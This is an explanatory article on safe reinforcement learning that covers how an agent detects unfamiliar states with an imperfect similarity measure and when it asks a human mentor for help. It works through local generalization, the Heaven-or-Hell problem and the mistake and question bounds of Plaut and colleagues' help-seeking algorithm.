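# Detecting unfamiliar states in safe reinforcement learning when state similarity is measured imperfectly

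## Why an agent needs to recognise unfamiliar states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns how to behave from the results of its actions. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks in which bad results do real harm. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning to do as well as possible on tasks where the system must also perform reasonably or respect safety constraints during learning, in later use, or both.

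One family of safe reinforcement learning methods lets the agent act alone only in situations that resemble its past experience. In other situations, the agent hands control to a human supervisor or switches to a behaviour that its designers trust to be safe. These methods need a numerical measure of how similar two situations are, and their mathematical guarantees assume that the agent computes it without error. Real similarity measurements contain errors, so it matters how safe the agent remains when they occur.

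### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a robot carries parcels around an office building. At each time step it observes a *state*, which is a description of its situation, including where it is, what it is carrying and what its sensors register about the floor. It then chooses an *action*, such as driving on or turning back. After each action it receives a *reward*, a number that the designers set high for a delivered parcel and low for wasted time. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and learning means finding a policy that yields more reward over the whole run.

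The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent usually starts without knowing the transition function or the rewards.

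Some actions have effects that the agent cannot undo. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object out of its own reach. The arm cannot bring the object back, but a person can put it back on the table. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, prefers the word "irreparable" to "irreversible", because people can adequately repair some errors that nobody can reverse. If the delivery robot scratches a door, a painter can cover the scratch, but if it slides down a stairwell and lands on somebody, nothing it does afterwards makes up for that. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call irreparable errors "catastrophes" and observe that a self-driving car cannot compensate for a crash by driving well later.

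### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

Reinforcement learning agents usually learn by trying actions and keeping what works, but this fails when errors are irreparable. The "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why, using a Markov decision process with only three states. The agent starts in a state with two actions, neither of which it has tried. One action leads permanently to Heaven, where the agent receives a reward of 1 at every time step, and the other leads permanently to Hell, where it receives 0.

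Suppose the delivery robot, which has driven only on carpet and tile, reaches a junction where both corridors have a new floor of polished stone. Its sensors register no difference between the corridors, but in one its wheels would grip and it would reach a wing full of customers, while in the other it would slip on a film of wax and fall down the stairwell, which would disable it permanently.

Now suppose there are two possible buildings. In building A the north corridor is the good one, and in building B it is the south corridor. Before its first move the robot has observed nothing that differs between A and B, so it goes north with the same probability *p* in both. In a run of *T* time steps, a person who knows the building collects a reward of 1 on every step after the first. The robot's *regret* is that person's total reward minus the robot's expected total reward. It is (1 − *p*)(*T*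 − 1) in building A and *p*(*T* − 1) in building B. These add up to *T* − 1, so in at least one of the buildings the regret is (*T* − 1)/2 or more, whatever *p* is. This bound grows linearly with *T*, so a longer run does not help.

Cleverer exploration does not help either, because the robot can only get the missing information by taking an action that may be fatal. If the robot could wait at the junction for a reward of 0, it would avoid the damage, but its total reward would be no better than in Hell. Plaut and colleagues describe this as a dilemma in which an agent should neither neglect an untried action that might lead to paradise nor risk taking it.

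Most of learning theory sets aside mistakes that an agent cannot undo. Some results assume that somebody periodically resets the agent to its starting point, and others that every state can be reached from every other. Other results judge the agent only on how well it does from wherever it has ended up, so a robot that has fallen down the stairs is not marked down for the fall. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of an agent that jumps into a trap and still counts as optimal in the long run, because it does as well as any agent could inside the trap. These assumptions are reasonable for a video game, but they leave out the danger to a machine on a real staircase.

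### Help, and when to use it

At the junction, the robot lacks information from any source other than its own trials. A *mentor*, a supervisor who shows on request the action he or she would take in the current state, can supply it. Asking the mentor once at the junction makes Heaven or Hell an easy problem. The mentor need not be perfect, because Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the reward the mentor would have earned rather than against the best possible policy.

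When no mentor answers, the agent can use a *safe fallback policy*, meaning behaviour that is safe but perhaps unrewarding, such as stopping. This is a weaker remedy than a mentor's help, because stopping keeps the robot off the stairs but doesn't help it find the good corridor. The two remedies can also be combined, since a person may take a while to respond and the robot can use the fallback policy while it waits.

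A robot that asks for help before every movement is effectively remote-controlled, and one that always stops delivers nothing. Plaut adds that constant supervision becomes impractical as the number of deployed systems grows, and that people may be too slow to check every action before it happens. Plaut and colleagues therefore aim for an agent whose average regret per time step and rate of asking for help both approach zero as the run gets longer. An agent can meet both goals only if it saves its questions for the states where it needs help.

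Plaut doubts that anyone can remove the need to recognise unfamiliar states by training an agent on every possible state beforehand, at least in a sufficiently general environment. This is partly because the world keeps changing and will produce situations that did not exist at training time. The agent also can't always work out the right response from its training data. Plaut's example is a coffee-making robot that has only trained on a clear worktop and then finds a vase there. Its training data are compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral.

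### Measuring familiarity

The agent therefore needs a way to recognise an *unfamiliar* (or out-of-distribution) state, which is one that lies too far from the states it has learned from. Researchers call this task *out-of-distribution detection*. Closely related work goes by names such as anomaly detection, novelty detection and outlier detection.

"Far" requires a *state similarity measure*, meaning any rule that gives a number for how alike two states are. Here a small distance means that they are very alike. Suppose that the delivery robot describes a floor by two readings between 0 and 1, roughness and gloss. Carpet reads (0.8, 0.1) and tile (0.3, 0.4). The polished stone reads (0.2, 0.9). With ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the stone's nearest neighbour among the known floors is tile, at

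√((0.2 − 0.3)² + (0.9 − 0.4)²) ≈ 0.51.

A patch of worn carpet that reads (0.7, 0.1) is 0.1 from ordinary carpet. The *familiarity threshold*, ε, is the distance beyond which the agent treats a state as unfamiliar. With ε = 0.2, the robot drives over the worn carpet by itself and asks for help at the stone. The rule makes sense only if the right action in one state is nearly right in nearby states, an assumption Plaut and colleagues call local generalization.

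Such a detector can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is an unfamiliar state that the detector labels familiar. If dust on the gloss sensor makes the stone read 0.4 instead of 0.9, the measured distance to tile shrinks to 0.1, and the robot drives onto the stone at its usual speed for tile. A *false alarm* is a familiar state that the detector labels unfamiliar. If sunlight raises the gloss reading of ordinary carpet to 0.5, the measured distance to the nearest known floor is 0.4, and the robot stops unnecessarily. A badly chosen threshold can cause both errors even with perfect sensors. At ε = 0.6 the robot misses the stone, and at ε = 0.05 it raises a false alarm over worn carpet.

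A miss reduces safety because neither the mentor nor the fallback policy comes into play. Whether an accident follows then depends on luck, since the stone might happen to grip. A false alarm reduces performance by wasting the mentor's time or delaying a parcel. Where errors are irreparable, a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm. A single miss at the top of the stairs can end the run, while a hundred false alarms cause a hundred interruptions.

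False alarms do more harm when the robot has no mentor. A mentor who answers an unnecessary question still gives the robot a demonstration to store, which makes the same alarm less likely next time. A robot that stops without asking anyone doesn't learn what would have happened if it had kept driving, so it may stop at the same sunny patch every morning.

### Two early distance rules

The practice of acting alone only near stored examples predates the theory about it. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009) describes an agent that learns by imitating a human teacher. Before each action, the agent computes the Euclidean distance from its current state to the nearest state in which the teacher has demonstrated an action. It acts alone only if this distance is below a threshold and its classifier, which predicts the teacher's action, is confident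 enough. Otherwise it pauses and requests a demonstration. The distance threshold is three times the average distance between a stored example and its nearest neighbour, so it adapts to the density of the examples.

The agent needs both tests because they detect different problems. Confidence is low in ambiguous states, where the teacher has acted differently in similar-looking situations. But confidence can be high in unfamiliar states. For example, if the teacher's examples form a ring around an empty region, many classifiers are most confident in the middle of that region.

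Chernova and Veloso tried the method on a simulated motorway, with a car that could change lanes but not speed. When the agent could only ask for help, using automatically adjusted confidence thresholds, it stopped asking after 504 demonstrations but still spent 1.9% of its time steps in contact with another car. When the teacher could also correct mistakes after they happened, the agent no longer collided after 703 demonstrations. It had 188 collisions while learning, compared with 278 for an agent that learned from corrections alone. Asking therefore prevented many errors, but far too few for a setting where a single crash cannot be undone. None of the comparisons isolates the contribution of the distance test. The simulator also paused whenever the agent requested a demonstration, which would not happen on a real motorway.

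García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar test to agents that learn from reward, replacing the teacher with a safe but mediocre automatic controller. The agent first copies the controller, storing states and actions as "cases", and then makes small random changes to the stored actions to find better ones. A state counts as known if the nearest case lies within a Euclidean distance θ. In any other state, the controller takes over until the agent returns to a known state. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between successive states in a run of the controller, which was 0.01 for parking a car and 0.3 for hovering a helicopter. They warn that with a wrong θ, the agent can mistake an unknown state for a known one (a miss in the sense above), which can lead to damage.

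The parking results show a trade-off between safety and reward. With no random changes, the car hit nothing but did not improve on the behaviour it had copied. The setting that earned the most reward produced an average of 78.8 collisions in 500 trials, and larger changes caused more collisions and earned less reward. García and Fernández then switched off the random changes and made the steering noisier than it had been when the agent built its store of cases. The car hit the wall repeatedly, even though the controller took over in every state that the distance test labelled unknown. The collision counts do not separate cases in which the test missed an unknown state from cases in which it detected one but the controller failed to prevent a collision.

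Both thresholds are rules of thumb. One is based on the spacing of the data and the other on how fast the agent moves through its states, and neither depends on how quickly danger grows with distance. Plaut and colleagues later proved a guarantee for an agent that uses such a nearest-neighbour test, with a threshold chosen to suit the proof. The proof requires exact distances, which they list as a limitation and compare to requiring a perfect out-of-distribution detector, something nobody yet knows how to build.

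## What a similarity measure must guarantee

A distance between states helps with safety only if it reflects which actions are safe. Local generalization is the assumption that connects the two. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, write it as an inequality that holds for all pairs of states *s* and *s′* at every time step:

|μ(*s*, m(*s*)) − μ(*s*, m(*s′*))| ≤ *L* · ‖*s* − *s′*‖.

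m(*s*) is the action the mentor would take in state *s*. The payoff μ(*s*, *a*) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on the current time step if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, given no catastrophe so far. Each state is written as a list of numbers, ‖*s* − *s′*‖ is the straight-line distance between the two states, and *L* is a positive constant.

Both payoffs are for acting in *s*, the agent's current state. The left side is the difference in payoff between the action the mentor would choose in *s* and the one the mentor would choose in *s′*. If the mentor would choose the same action in both states, the left side is zero however far apart they are, so the inequality restricts only pairs of states in which the mentor would act differently.

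Suppose *L* = 0.2 for the delivery robot. Treating the worn carpet like ordinary carpet, 0.1 away, lowers the robot's chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.02, while treating the polished stone like tile, 0.51 away, could lower it by about 0.10. At a distance of 5 or more the inequality is useless, because no probability can fall by more than 1.

The mentor's policy must stay fixed over time, though the payoffs may change. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, warn that in a changing environment, an action the mentor once took in a state may no longer be safe there. If a cleaner waxes the stone overnight, the mentor will drive more slowly in the morning, so the state description must include the wax.

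For Markov decision processes, Plaut and colleagues apply the same condition to the probabilities of the next state. They replace the difference in payoffs with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. Their main theorem does not require this condition on the rewards.

This version is very strict when movements are predictable. Suppose the robot always ends up exactly where it steers, and the mentor turns left at one spot and right at another a centimetre away. The two actions lead to different next states, so the total variation distance is 1 and *L* must be at least 1 per centimetre, even if both routes are safe.

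### Good and bad encodings

A state's *encoding* is the list of numbers that describes it, which can include much more than physical position. Plaut and colleagues use the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks if their density, location and other features are similar, so a doctor's decision about one is probably safe for the other. But if the risk rises abruptly above 3 mm, an encoding that treats size as a single number may break the assumption.

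For example, suppose the doctor ignores spots of up to 3 mm and orders a biopsy for anything larger. Ignoring a larger spot lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 0.99 to 0.59, a loss of 0.4. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are 0.1 apart, so *L* must be at least 4. A 3.01 mm spot raises this minimum to 40, and since there is always a spot closer to the limit, no value of *L* works.

It helps to add a second coordinate that is 0 for spots of up to 3 mm and 1 for larger ones. Any two spots on opposite sides of the limit are then at least 1 apart, and *L* = 0.4 is enough. Measuring in micrometres doesn't help, because it divides *L* by 1,000 and multiplies every distance by 1,000.

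A similarity measure can therefore fail in two ways that need different repairs. First, the encoding may violate local generalization. If the robot records only roughness and gloss, and a film of wax changes neither, then the distance between dry stone and waxed stone is exactly 0. The mentor's action for dry stone may be disastrous on waxed stone, and no *L* can allow for that, since *L* times 0 is 0. The robot needs to record a property that wax does change, because better sensors for roughness and gloss would make no difference.

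Alternatively, the encoding may be sound but the agent may miscompute the distance. For example, dust on the gloss sensor may make the stone appear 0.1 from tile instead of 0.51. Local generalization still holds for the true distance, so the possible loss is still about 0.10, but the agent acts as if it were 0.02. Cleaning the sensor fixes this error. Plaut and colleagues suggest that future work address both kinds of failure, with a more realistic model of out-of-distribution detection and a less strict version of local generalization.

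### What the agent has to compute

In familiar states, the agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm, called its default algorithm. When this algorithm proposes an action *a*, the agent finds the distance from the current state to the nearest stored state in which the mentor took *a*. If that distance is at most the familiarity threshold ε, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor. The agent needs neither the encoding nor *L* to do this.

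A stored state is irrelevant if its action differs from the proposed one, however close the state is. If the robot proposes to drive on, a nearby spot where the mentor turned back is not evidence that driving on is safe.

This rule limits the loss from any single mistake. Let *s* be the present state and *s′* the nearest stored state in which the mentor took *a*. Then *a* = m(*s′*), and by local generalization the payoff of *a* in *s* is at most *L*‖*s* − *s′*‖ below the payoff of the mentor's action in *s*. Since the agent acts alone only when ‖*s* − *s′*‖ ≤ ε, the loss is at most *L*ε. This is Lemma B.2 in *Avoiding Catastrophe*, which writes the threshold as ε^(1/*n*) for states with *n* coordinates.

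The agent never uses *L* in this procedure, and any method that returns the correct nearest distance will work. But someone who doesn't know *L* can't calculate the risk *L*ε. Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by using a smaller threshold for longer runs, so that *L*ε approaches zero whatever *L* is. This guarantee is about sufficiently long runs, so a hospital or a robot's owner can't use it to calculate the risk of a particular run.

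### Why the assumption is necessary but not sufficient

Plaut and colleagues also prove that an agent cannot do without local generalization. Their Theorem E.2 concerns an otherwise easy setting. The state is a number between 0 and 1, drawn uniformly at random at each step. There are two actions, and the mentor takes action 1 inside a single interval and action 0 everywhere else.

Such policies are simple by the usual standard, the *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of states to which a class of policies can assign every possible combination of actions. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, because an interval that contains two points also contains every point between them. The states are also easy, because uniform draws are the mildest case of *smoothed* inputs, where an adversary chooses the probability distribution of the next state but cannot concentrate it too heavily on any region.

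Even here, if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of time steps *T*, there are environments in which the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if it runs long enough. For example, suppose the agent runs for 1,000,000 steps and asks at most 100 questions. The range from 0 to 1 is divided into 10,000 equal sections, one of which is chosen at random as the mentor's interval, and any departure from the mentor's action causes a catastrophe.

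The agent can ask about at most 100 sections, so it has at most a 1% chance of finding the special one. The state lands in each section about 100 times. If the agent takes action 0 in every section it hasn't asked about, it causes a catastrophe when the state lands in the special section. If it tries action 1 in one of them, it has almost certainly chosen the wrong section. Either way, its chance of getting through the run safely is about 1%.

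Local generalization excludes this environment, because the payoff of action 0 drops from 1 to 0 at the edge of the special section. But Theorem 4.1 shows that local generalization isn't enough by itself when the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. In the proof, a coin toss decides the mentor's action separately for each section, so asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. The wrong action lowers the payoff by *L* times the distance to the nearest edge of the section, so it is harmless at the edges and riskiest in the middle. Local generalization holds because any state where the mentor acts differently lies beyond an edge.

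Each mistake now does little harm, but the agent makes very many of them. With 10,000 sections and *L* = 1, the wrong action lowers the payoff by 0.000025 on average. An agent with 100 questions has to guess in nearly every section, so it is wrong on about 500,000 of the 1,000,000 steps. These losses add up to 12.5, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run is roughly e^(−12.5), or about four in a million.

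If there were as many sections as time steps, each mistake would cause so little loss that the total would stay near *L*/8. The proof therefore uses roughly √(*QT*) sections, where *Q* is the expected number of questions. This is far more than *Q*, so the agent cannot ask about most sections, and far fewer than *T*, so the losses grow without limit. By Corollary 4.1.1, the worst-case chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to zero as *T* grows, even if the mentor never causes one.

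These worst-case results show that no algorithm asking so few questions is safe in all the environments they cover, though an agent may still be safe in some buildings. The second proof also depends on policies whose VC dimension grows with *T*. If the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are smoothed, local generalization is enough for an agent to become safe and self-sufficient, as the next section explains.

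### The link to Lipschitz continuity

*Lipschitz continuity* is a more common assumption in learning theory. For payoffs, it means that the payoff of any fixed action differs between two states by at most *L* times the distance between them. If the mentor always takes the safest action, this implies local generalization with the constant 2*L* (Proposition E.1).

The proof has three steps. Suppose the agent is in *s* and uses the mentor's action for *s′*, at a distance *d*.

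1. By Lipschitz continuity, the action's payoff in *s* is at most *Ld* below its payoff in *s′*.
2. In *s′*, this action is at least as good as the mentor's action for *s*, because the mentor chooses the best action there.
3. By Lipschitz continuity again, the mentor's action for *s* has a payoff in *s′* at most *Ld* below its payoff in *s*.

Altogether, the agent loses at most 2*Ld*.

The middle step can fail if the mentor makes poor choices. Suppose one action always has a payoff of 1 and another always has a payoff of 0.5, whatever the state. These payoffs are perfectly smooth. But if the mentor takes the better action in one state and the worse action in a state almost no distance away, an agent that copies the worse action in the first state gets 0.5 less than the mentor would. The guarantees allow an imperfect mentor, but not one whose choices vary this erratically between nearby states.

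Local generalization can also hold where Lipschitz continuity fails. For example, if the mentor takes the same action in every state, local generalization holds no matter how sharply payoffs vary between states.

### Methods that need no similarity measure

Theorem E.2 shows that an agent needs some assumption about states it hasn't asked about, but the assumption need not involve distance. Cohen and Hutter's agent uses Bayesian inference instead. It starts with a countable list of possible models of the world and a *prior*, which gives each model an initial probability. It then updates these probabilities with each observation to form a *posterior*.

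To choose an action, Cohen and Hutter's agent collects the most probable models until they cover, say, 95% of the posterior. It then follows the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of those models. To decide whether to ask for help, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It hands control to the mentor if the result exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if that estimate is zero.

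The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking approaches zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety result that the distance-based work lacks. For any event in a chosen complexity class, designers can make the probability that the agent never causes that event for the first time as high as they like. The designers don't have to know how to specify the event formally, and the environment doesn't have to be a Markov decision process.

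This approach requires the true model of the world to be on the list of candidate models, and computing the posterior is intractable in general. Plaut and colleagues add that the reward guarantee covers only the agent's performance from whatever state it has reached.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) restricts the problem to a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes how the world works and how the mentor behaves. The agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses it still considers plausible. If any of them implies that the mentor would never take that action in that state, the agent lets the mentor act instead. The agent therefore decides when to defer using disagreement between hypotheses, rather than the distance between states that other methods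 use.

Kosoy requires a mentor who takes only actions that do no long-term damage and has at least some small probability of taking the best one. The agent can then approach the best possible policy, even if the mentor usually does worse. The bound on regret grows roughly as *N*^1.5 for *N* hypotheses, so the guarantee weakens as the set of hypotheses grows. Plaut and colleagues describe the bound as linear in the number of states, but Kosoy states it in terms of *N* and leaves bounds in terms of states to future work.

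With finitely many states, an agent can also do without Bayesian inference. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard, Mann and colleagues (2019) let the learner request additional information, without which it could not solve problems like "Heaven or Hell". According to Plaut and colleagues, the learner gets this information from trial runs that start in the current state. Both the number of trial runs and the regret can grow linearly with *T* in the worst case, depending on how bad an irreversible action can be.

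If there are finitely many states, the agent can eventually ask about every one, so it only has to recognise states it has seen before. Asking about every state becomes infeasible as the number of sensor readings that describe a state grows. Two readings with 1,000 possible values each give a million states, and ten give 10^30. With a similarity measure, the agent can apply one answer to a neighbourhood of similar states, although the number of neighbourhoods also rises steeply with the number of readings.

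### The problem of close calls

Plaut argues that any assumption resembling Lipschitz continuity will struggle when two situations are similar but only one is irreparable. For example, a car that comes within inches of a collision is undamaged, but its situation was very similar to one that ends in a crash.

Some close calls fit the assumption well. Payoffs are probabilities, and the inequality compares the chances of a crash rather than actual outcomes, so two cars that take the same blind bend at the same speed can have equal payoffs even if only one of them meets a lorry.

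A cautious mentor also helps. Suppose the delivery robot moves 10 cm per step, so driving on is fatal if the stairwell is within 10 cm and safe otherwise. If the mentor turns back at 50 cm, any state where driving on is fatal is at least 40 cm from any state where the mentor would drive on. Local generalization for payoffs then holds with *L* = 0.025 per centimetre, even though the payoff drops suddenly at 10 cm. If the mentor drives on until the last safe moment, no value of *L* works. The stricter condition on next states can fail even with the cautious mentor, because driving on and turning back lead to different places.

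As in the X-ray example, the general reply to the objection is that two situations that differ fatally are not really similar, and a suitable encoding keeps them apart. Such an encoding can always be made by adding a coordinate for the mentor's action to any description of the state, with different actions at least 1 apart. Payoffs differ by at most 1, so *L* = 1 is enough. But computing this coordinate for a new state requires already knowing what the mentor would do there, which is what the agent needs to find out.

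The reply therefore moves the difficulty from the encoding to the detector, which must assign a large distance between states that may look almost identical. Plaut and colleagues argue that recognising unfamiliar states is easier than constructing a full encoding, but still difficult. Plaut considers such smoothness assumptions justified in many contexts but probably not in all. It is still an open question whether standard out-of-distribution detectors in effect measure distance in a suitable encoding.

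## The help-seeking algorithm when distances are exact

If a detector returns exact distances in a suitable encoding, an agent can become both safe and self-sufficient. Plaut and colleagues proved the safety part in *Avoiding Catastrophe* but left open whether such an agent could also earn high reward in a Markov decision process with irreversible actions. Plaut and colleagues' *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) showed that it can. Both papers combine an ordinary learning algorithm with a distance test. The later paper lets designers choose the learning algorithm and calls the combined procedure Algorithm 2.

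### One time step of Algorithm 2

The designers supply a default algorithm, a familiarity threshold ε and the planned number of time steps *T*. The agent starts with an empty store of the mentor's answers. At each time step it does the following:

1. It observes the current state *s*.
2. The default algorithm proposes an action *a*. A random draw also decides whether the default algorithm will receive the mentor's answer for this state.
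3. The agent finds the distance from *s* to the nearest stored state in which the mentor took *a*. If there is no such state, the distance counts as infinite.
4. If the distance is greater than ε, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and stores the state together with that action.
5. Otherwise the agent takes *a*. If the random draw calls for a question, it also asks the mentor and passes the answer to the default algorithm, but it still takes *a*.

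The agent asks about unfamiliar states to protect itself at that moment. It also asks questions at random throughout the run, even in corridors that the delivery robot has crossed hundreds of times, so that the default algorithm can learn from the answers.

The default algorithm misses most of the answers about unfamiliar states, because it receives an answer only when the random draw selects that step. Because the selection is random, the answers it does receive are a fair sample of the whole run. If it also learned from every unfamiliar state, such states would be over-represented among the answers it learns from, and its usual guarantee would no longer apply directly.

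The agent also discards other answers that it could use. When it asks a random question in a familiar state, it learns what the mentor would do but takes its own action and doesn't store the answer. The proof would also work if the agent followed and stored these answers, because it only requires that every action come from the default algorithm or the mentor, and that every stored action be the mentor's.

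Step 3 ignores stored states in which the mentor took a different action, since they don't show that the proposed action is safe. Suppose ε = 0.2 and the robot is on polished stone with measured roughness and gloss of (0.2, 0.9). The mentor once turned back when on slightly glossier stone at (0.2, 0.95), and once kept driving when on tile at (0.3, 0.4). If the default algorithm proposes turning back, the nearest relevant state is 0.05 away, which is less than ε, so the robot turns back without asking. If it proposes driving on, the nearest relevant state is the tile, 0.51 away, which is more than ε, so the robot asks for help.

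A rule that ignored actions would give a distance of 0.05 in both cases and let the robot drive onto the stone. Under the same-action rule, a state can be familiar for one action and unfamiliar for another.

### Four learning problems and three reductions

A *reduction* turns any solution of one problem into a solution of another. Plaut and colleagues use three reductions to connect four problems, each harder than the one before:

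1. **Prediction with full feedback.** The agent predicts the mentor's action in each state and then learns the right answer. Mistakes have no lasting effect.
2. **Prediction with occasional feedback.** The agent learns the right answer only when it asks.
3. **Avoiding catastrophe.** Each action has some chance of causing irreparable harm, and the agent has to avoid harm almost as well as the mentor would in the same states.
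4. **Earning reward in a Markov decision process.** The agent's actions also determine which states it reaches, and it has to earn almost as much as the mentor would have earned from the same starting point.

The first problem is standard and has known solutions. The chain of reductions turns any sufficiently good solution to it into a solution to the fourth problem, so a better prediction algorithm gives a better guarantee for the robot. In their conference slides, Plaut and colleagues summarise the step to the third problem by saying that if an agent can learn a class of policies when catastrophes are impossible, it can also learn the class when they are possible, provided it has a mentor and can transfer knowledge between similar inputs.

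### What the default algorithm can learn

The designers give the default algorithm a *policy class*, which is a set of policies that includes the mentor's. Suppose they know that the mentor drives on when a floor's gloss is below some limit and turns back otherwise, but they don't know the limit. The policy class then contains one policy for each possible limit.

This class has a VC dimension of only 1. For any single floor, some limits make the robot turn back and others make it drive on, but no limit makes it turn back on the duller of two floors and drive on over the glossier one. But an adversary who chooses the floors can make the robot wrong every time. The first floor has a gloss of 0.5. If the robot predicts that the mentor will drive on, the mentor turns back, so the limit must be 0.5 or lower. The next floor has a gloss of 0.25, and the mentor again does the opposite of what the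 robot predicts. After 20 floors, the robot knows the limit to within a millionth but has made 20 mistakes, and the adversary can continue indefinitely.

The *Littlestone dimension* measures this difficulty as the number of mistakes an adversary can force while some policy in the class still fits every answer. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses the standard result that this dimension also equals the smallest number of mistakes a deterministic learner with full feedback can guarantee. The dimension is infinite if the gloss limit can be any number between 0 and 1. If there are only 1,024 possible limits, it is 10, because a robot that always predicts what most of the remaining limits imply rules out at least half of them with each mistake.

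Smoothed inputs allow an agent to learn policy classes with infinite Littlestone dimension. In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) let the adversary choose a probability distribution for each input, with a density at most 1/σ times that of the uniform distribution. At σ = 1 every input is uniformly random, while at σ = 0.01 the adversary can confine the next floor to as little as 1% of the gloss range. After 20 halvings, only about a millionth of the range is still undecided, so the adversary then has at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting it.

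Haghtalab and colleagues prove that an agent can learn from smoothed inputs whenever the policy class has finite VC dimension, even if the adversary reacts to everything the agent has done. Their regret bound grows roughly as √*T*. Plaut and colleagues need regret to grow more slowly, and they can achieve this because the class contains the mentor's policy, which makes no mistakes.

Their prediction algorithm replaces the policy class with a finite list of policies. If the class has VC dimension *d*, a list of at most (41*T*)^*d* policies is enough to include one that differs from the mentor on no more than a fraction 1/*T* of the state space. With smoothed inputs, that policy disagrees with the mentor on at most 1/σ steps of the run on average. The algorithm predicts by a weighted vote of the listed policies and cuts the weight of each policy that turns out to be wrong. Its expected number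 of mistakes grows as *d* log *T* + 1/σ. If the class instead has finite Littlestone dimension *d*, a different algorithm makes at most *d* mistakes and needs no smoothness.

Let *D* be the resulting number of mistakes with full feedback, which measures how complex the learning problem is. These results are for two actions. With more, the default algorithm can learn a separate yes-or-no prediction for each action, and the bounds on mistakes and questions add up over the actions.

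### From full feedback to occasional questions

The first reduction (Theorem 1) lets the agent learn without asking the mentor on every step. The agent asks on each step with probability *k*/*T*, so it asks *k* random questions on average over the *T* steps, and the prediction algorithm learns only from the steps where it asks. Those steps are representative because the random draw doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right. If the algorithm makes at most *D* mistakes on them, it makes at most (*T*/*k*)*D* on average over the whole run.

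For example, suppose the robot runs for 1,000,000 steps and asks at random on one step in ten. If the mentor uses one of 1,024 gloss limits, then *D* = 10, so the robot makes at most 10 mistakes on the steps where it learns the answer and at most about 100 in total.

*Avoiding Catastrophe* used a weaker version of this step. Plaut and colleagues relied on an existing bound for Hedge, a weighted-voting algorithm. That bound on mistakes grows with the square of *T*/*k*, so asking for help on one step in ten multiplied it by 100. The new reduction multiplies the bound by 10 and works with any full-feedback algorithm whose mistake bound has a suitable shape.

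### Why the total damage stays small

The second reduction (Theorem 5) adds the distance test. Its proof bounds the number of mistakes, the loss from each one, and the number of extra questions.

**The default algorithm makes few mistakes (Lemma 17).** A mistake here is a step on which the proposed action differs from the mentor's, whether or not the agent carries it out. The distance test changes what the robot does and therefore which states it reaches. The default algorithm's limit of about 100 mistakes still applies because it holds for any adversary, including one that reacts to the past. The limit also depends on the agent giving the default algorithm a simulated history, which records what the algorithm proposed rather than what the robot did.

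**Each mistake causes a loss of at most *L*ε (Lemma 18).** If the state is unfamiliar for the proposed action, the mentor takes over and the mistake causes no loss. If it is familiar, local generalization limits the loss to *L*ε, as in the previous section.

Multiplying the two limits gives the total expected damage, which is the sum over all steps of how much the agent lowers its chance of avoiding catastrophe compared with the mentor:

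expected damage ≤ *L*ε · (*T*/*k*)*D*.

The distance test makes the agent ask a limited number of questions (Lemma 23). It asks some of them when the default algorithm has proposed the wrong action, and there are at most as many of these as the algorithm makes mistakes. It asks the rest when the proposal was right but the agent had no sufficiently close evidence for it.

Suppose the mentor takes the same action in two states of this second sort. When the agent reached the later state, it had already stored the earlier one with that action, and the default algorithm proposed the same action. If the states were within ε of each other, the agent would not have asked for help, so they must be more than ε apart. A bounded region has room for only a limited number of points with this spacing, roughly (diameter/ε)^*n* for each action, where *n* is the number of coordinates.

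Plaut and colleagues warn in *Avoiding Catastrophe* that the store as a whole doesn't have this spacing. If the robot keeps proposing to drive onto the same patch of stone, it asks for help every time, and the store fills with nearly identical states in which the mentor turned back. The spacing argument doesn't cover these repeats, so the proof counts them as mistakes instead.

The total number of questions is therefore at most about

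*k* + (*T*/*k*)*D* + |*A*| · (diameter/ε)^*n*,

where |*A*| is the number of actions. The diameter is the largest distance between any two states the agent visits, so the state space itself can be unbounded.

### Choosing the settings

More random questions mean fewer mistakes, and a smaller threshold makes each mistake cheaper but leads to more questions about unfamiliar states. Plaut and colleagues choose

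*k* = *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) and ε = *T*^(−1/(*n*+1)).

As the run gets longer, the number of mistakes grows as *T*^(1/(2*n*+2)), but the cost of each one falls twice as fast in the exponent. Their product, the total damage, shrinks as *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)). Theorem 6 states the result, leaving out constant factors:

- The expected damage is at most *L* · *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)) · *D*.
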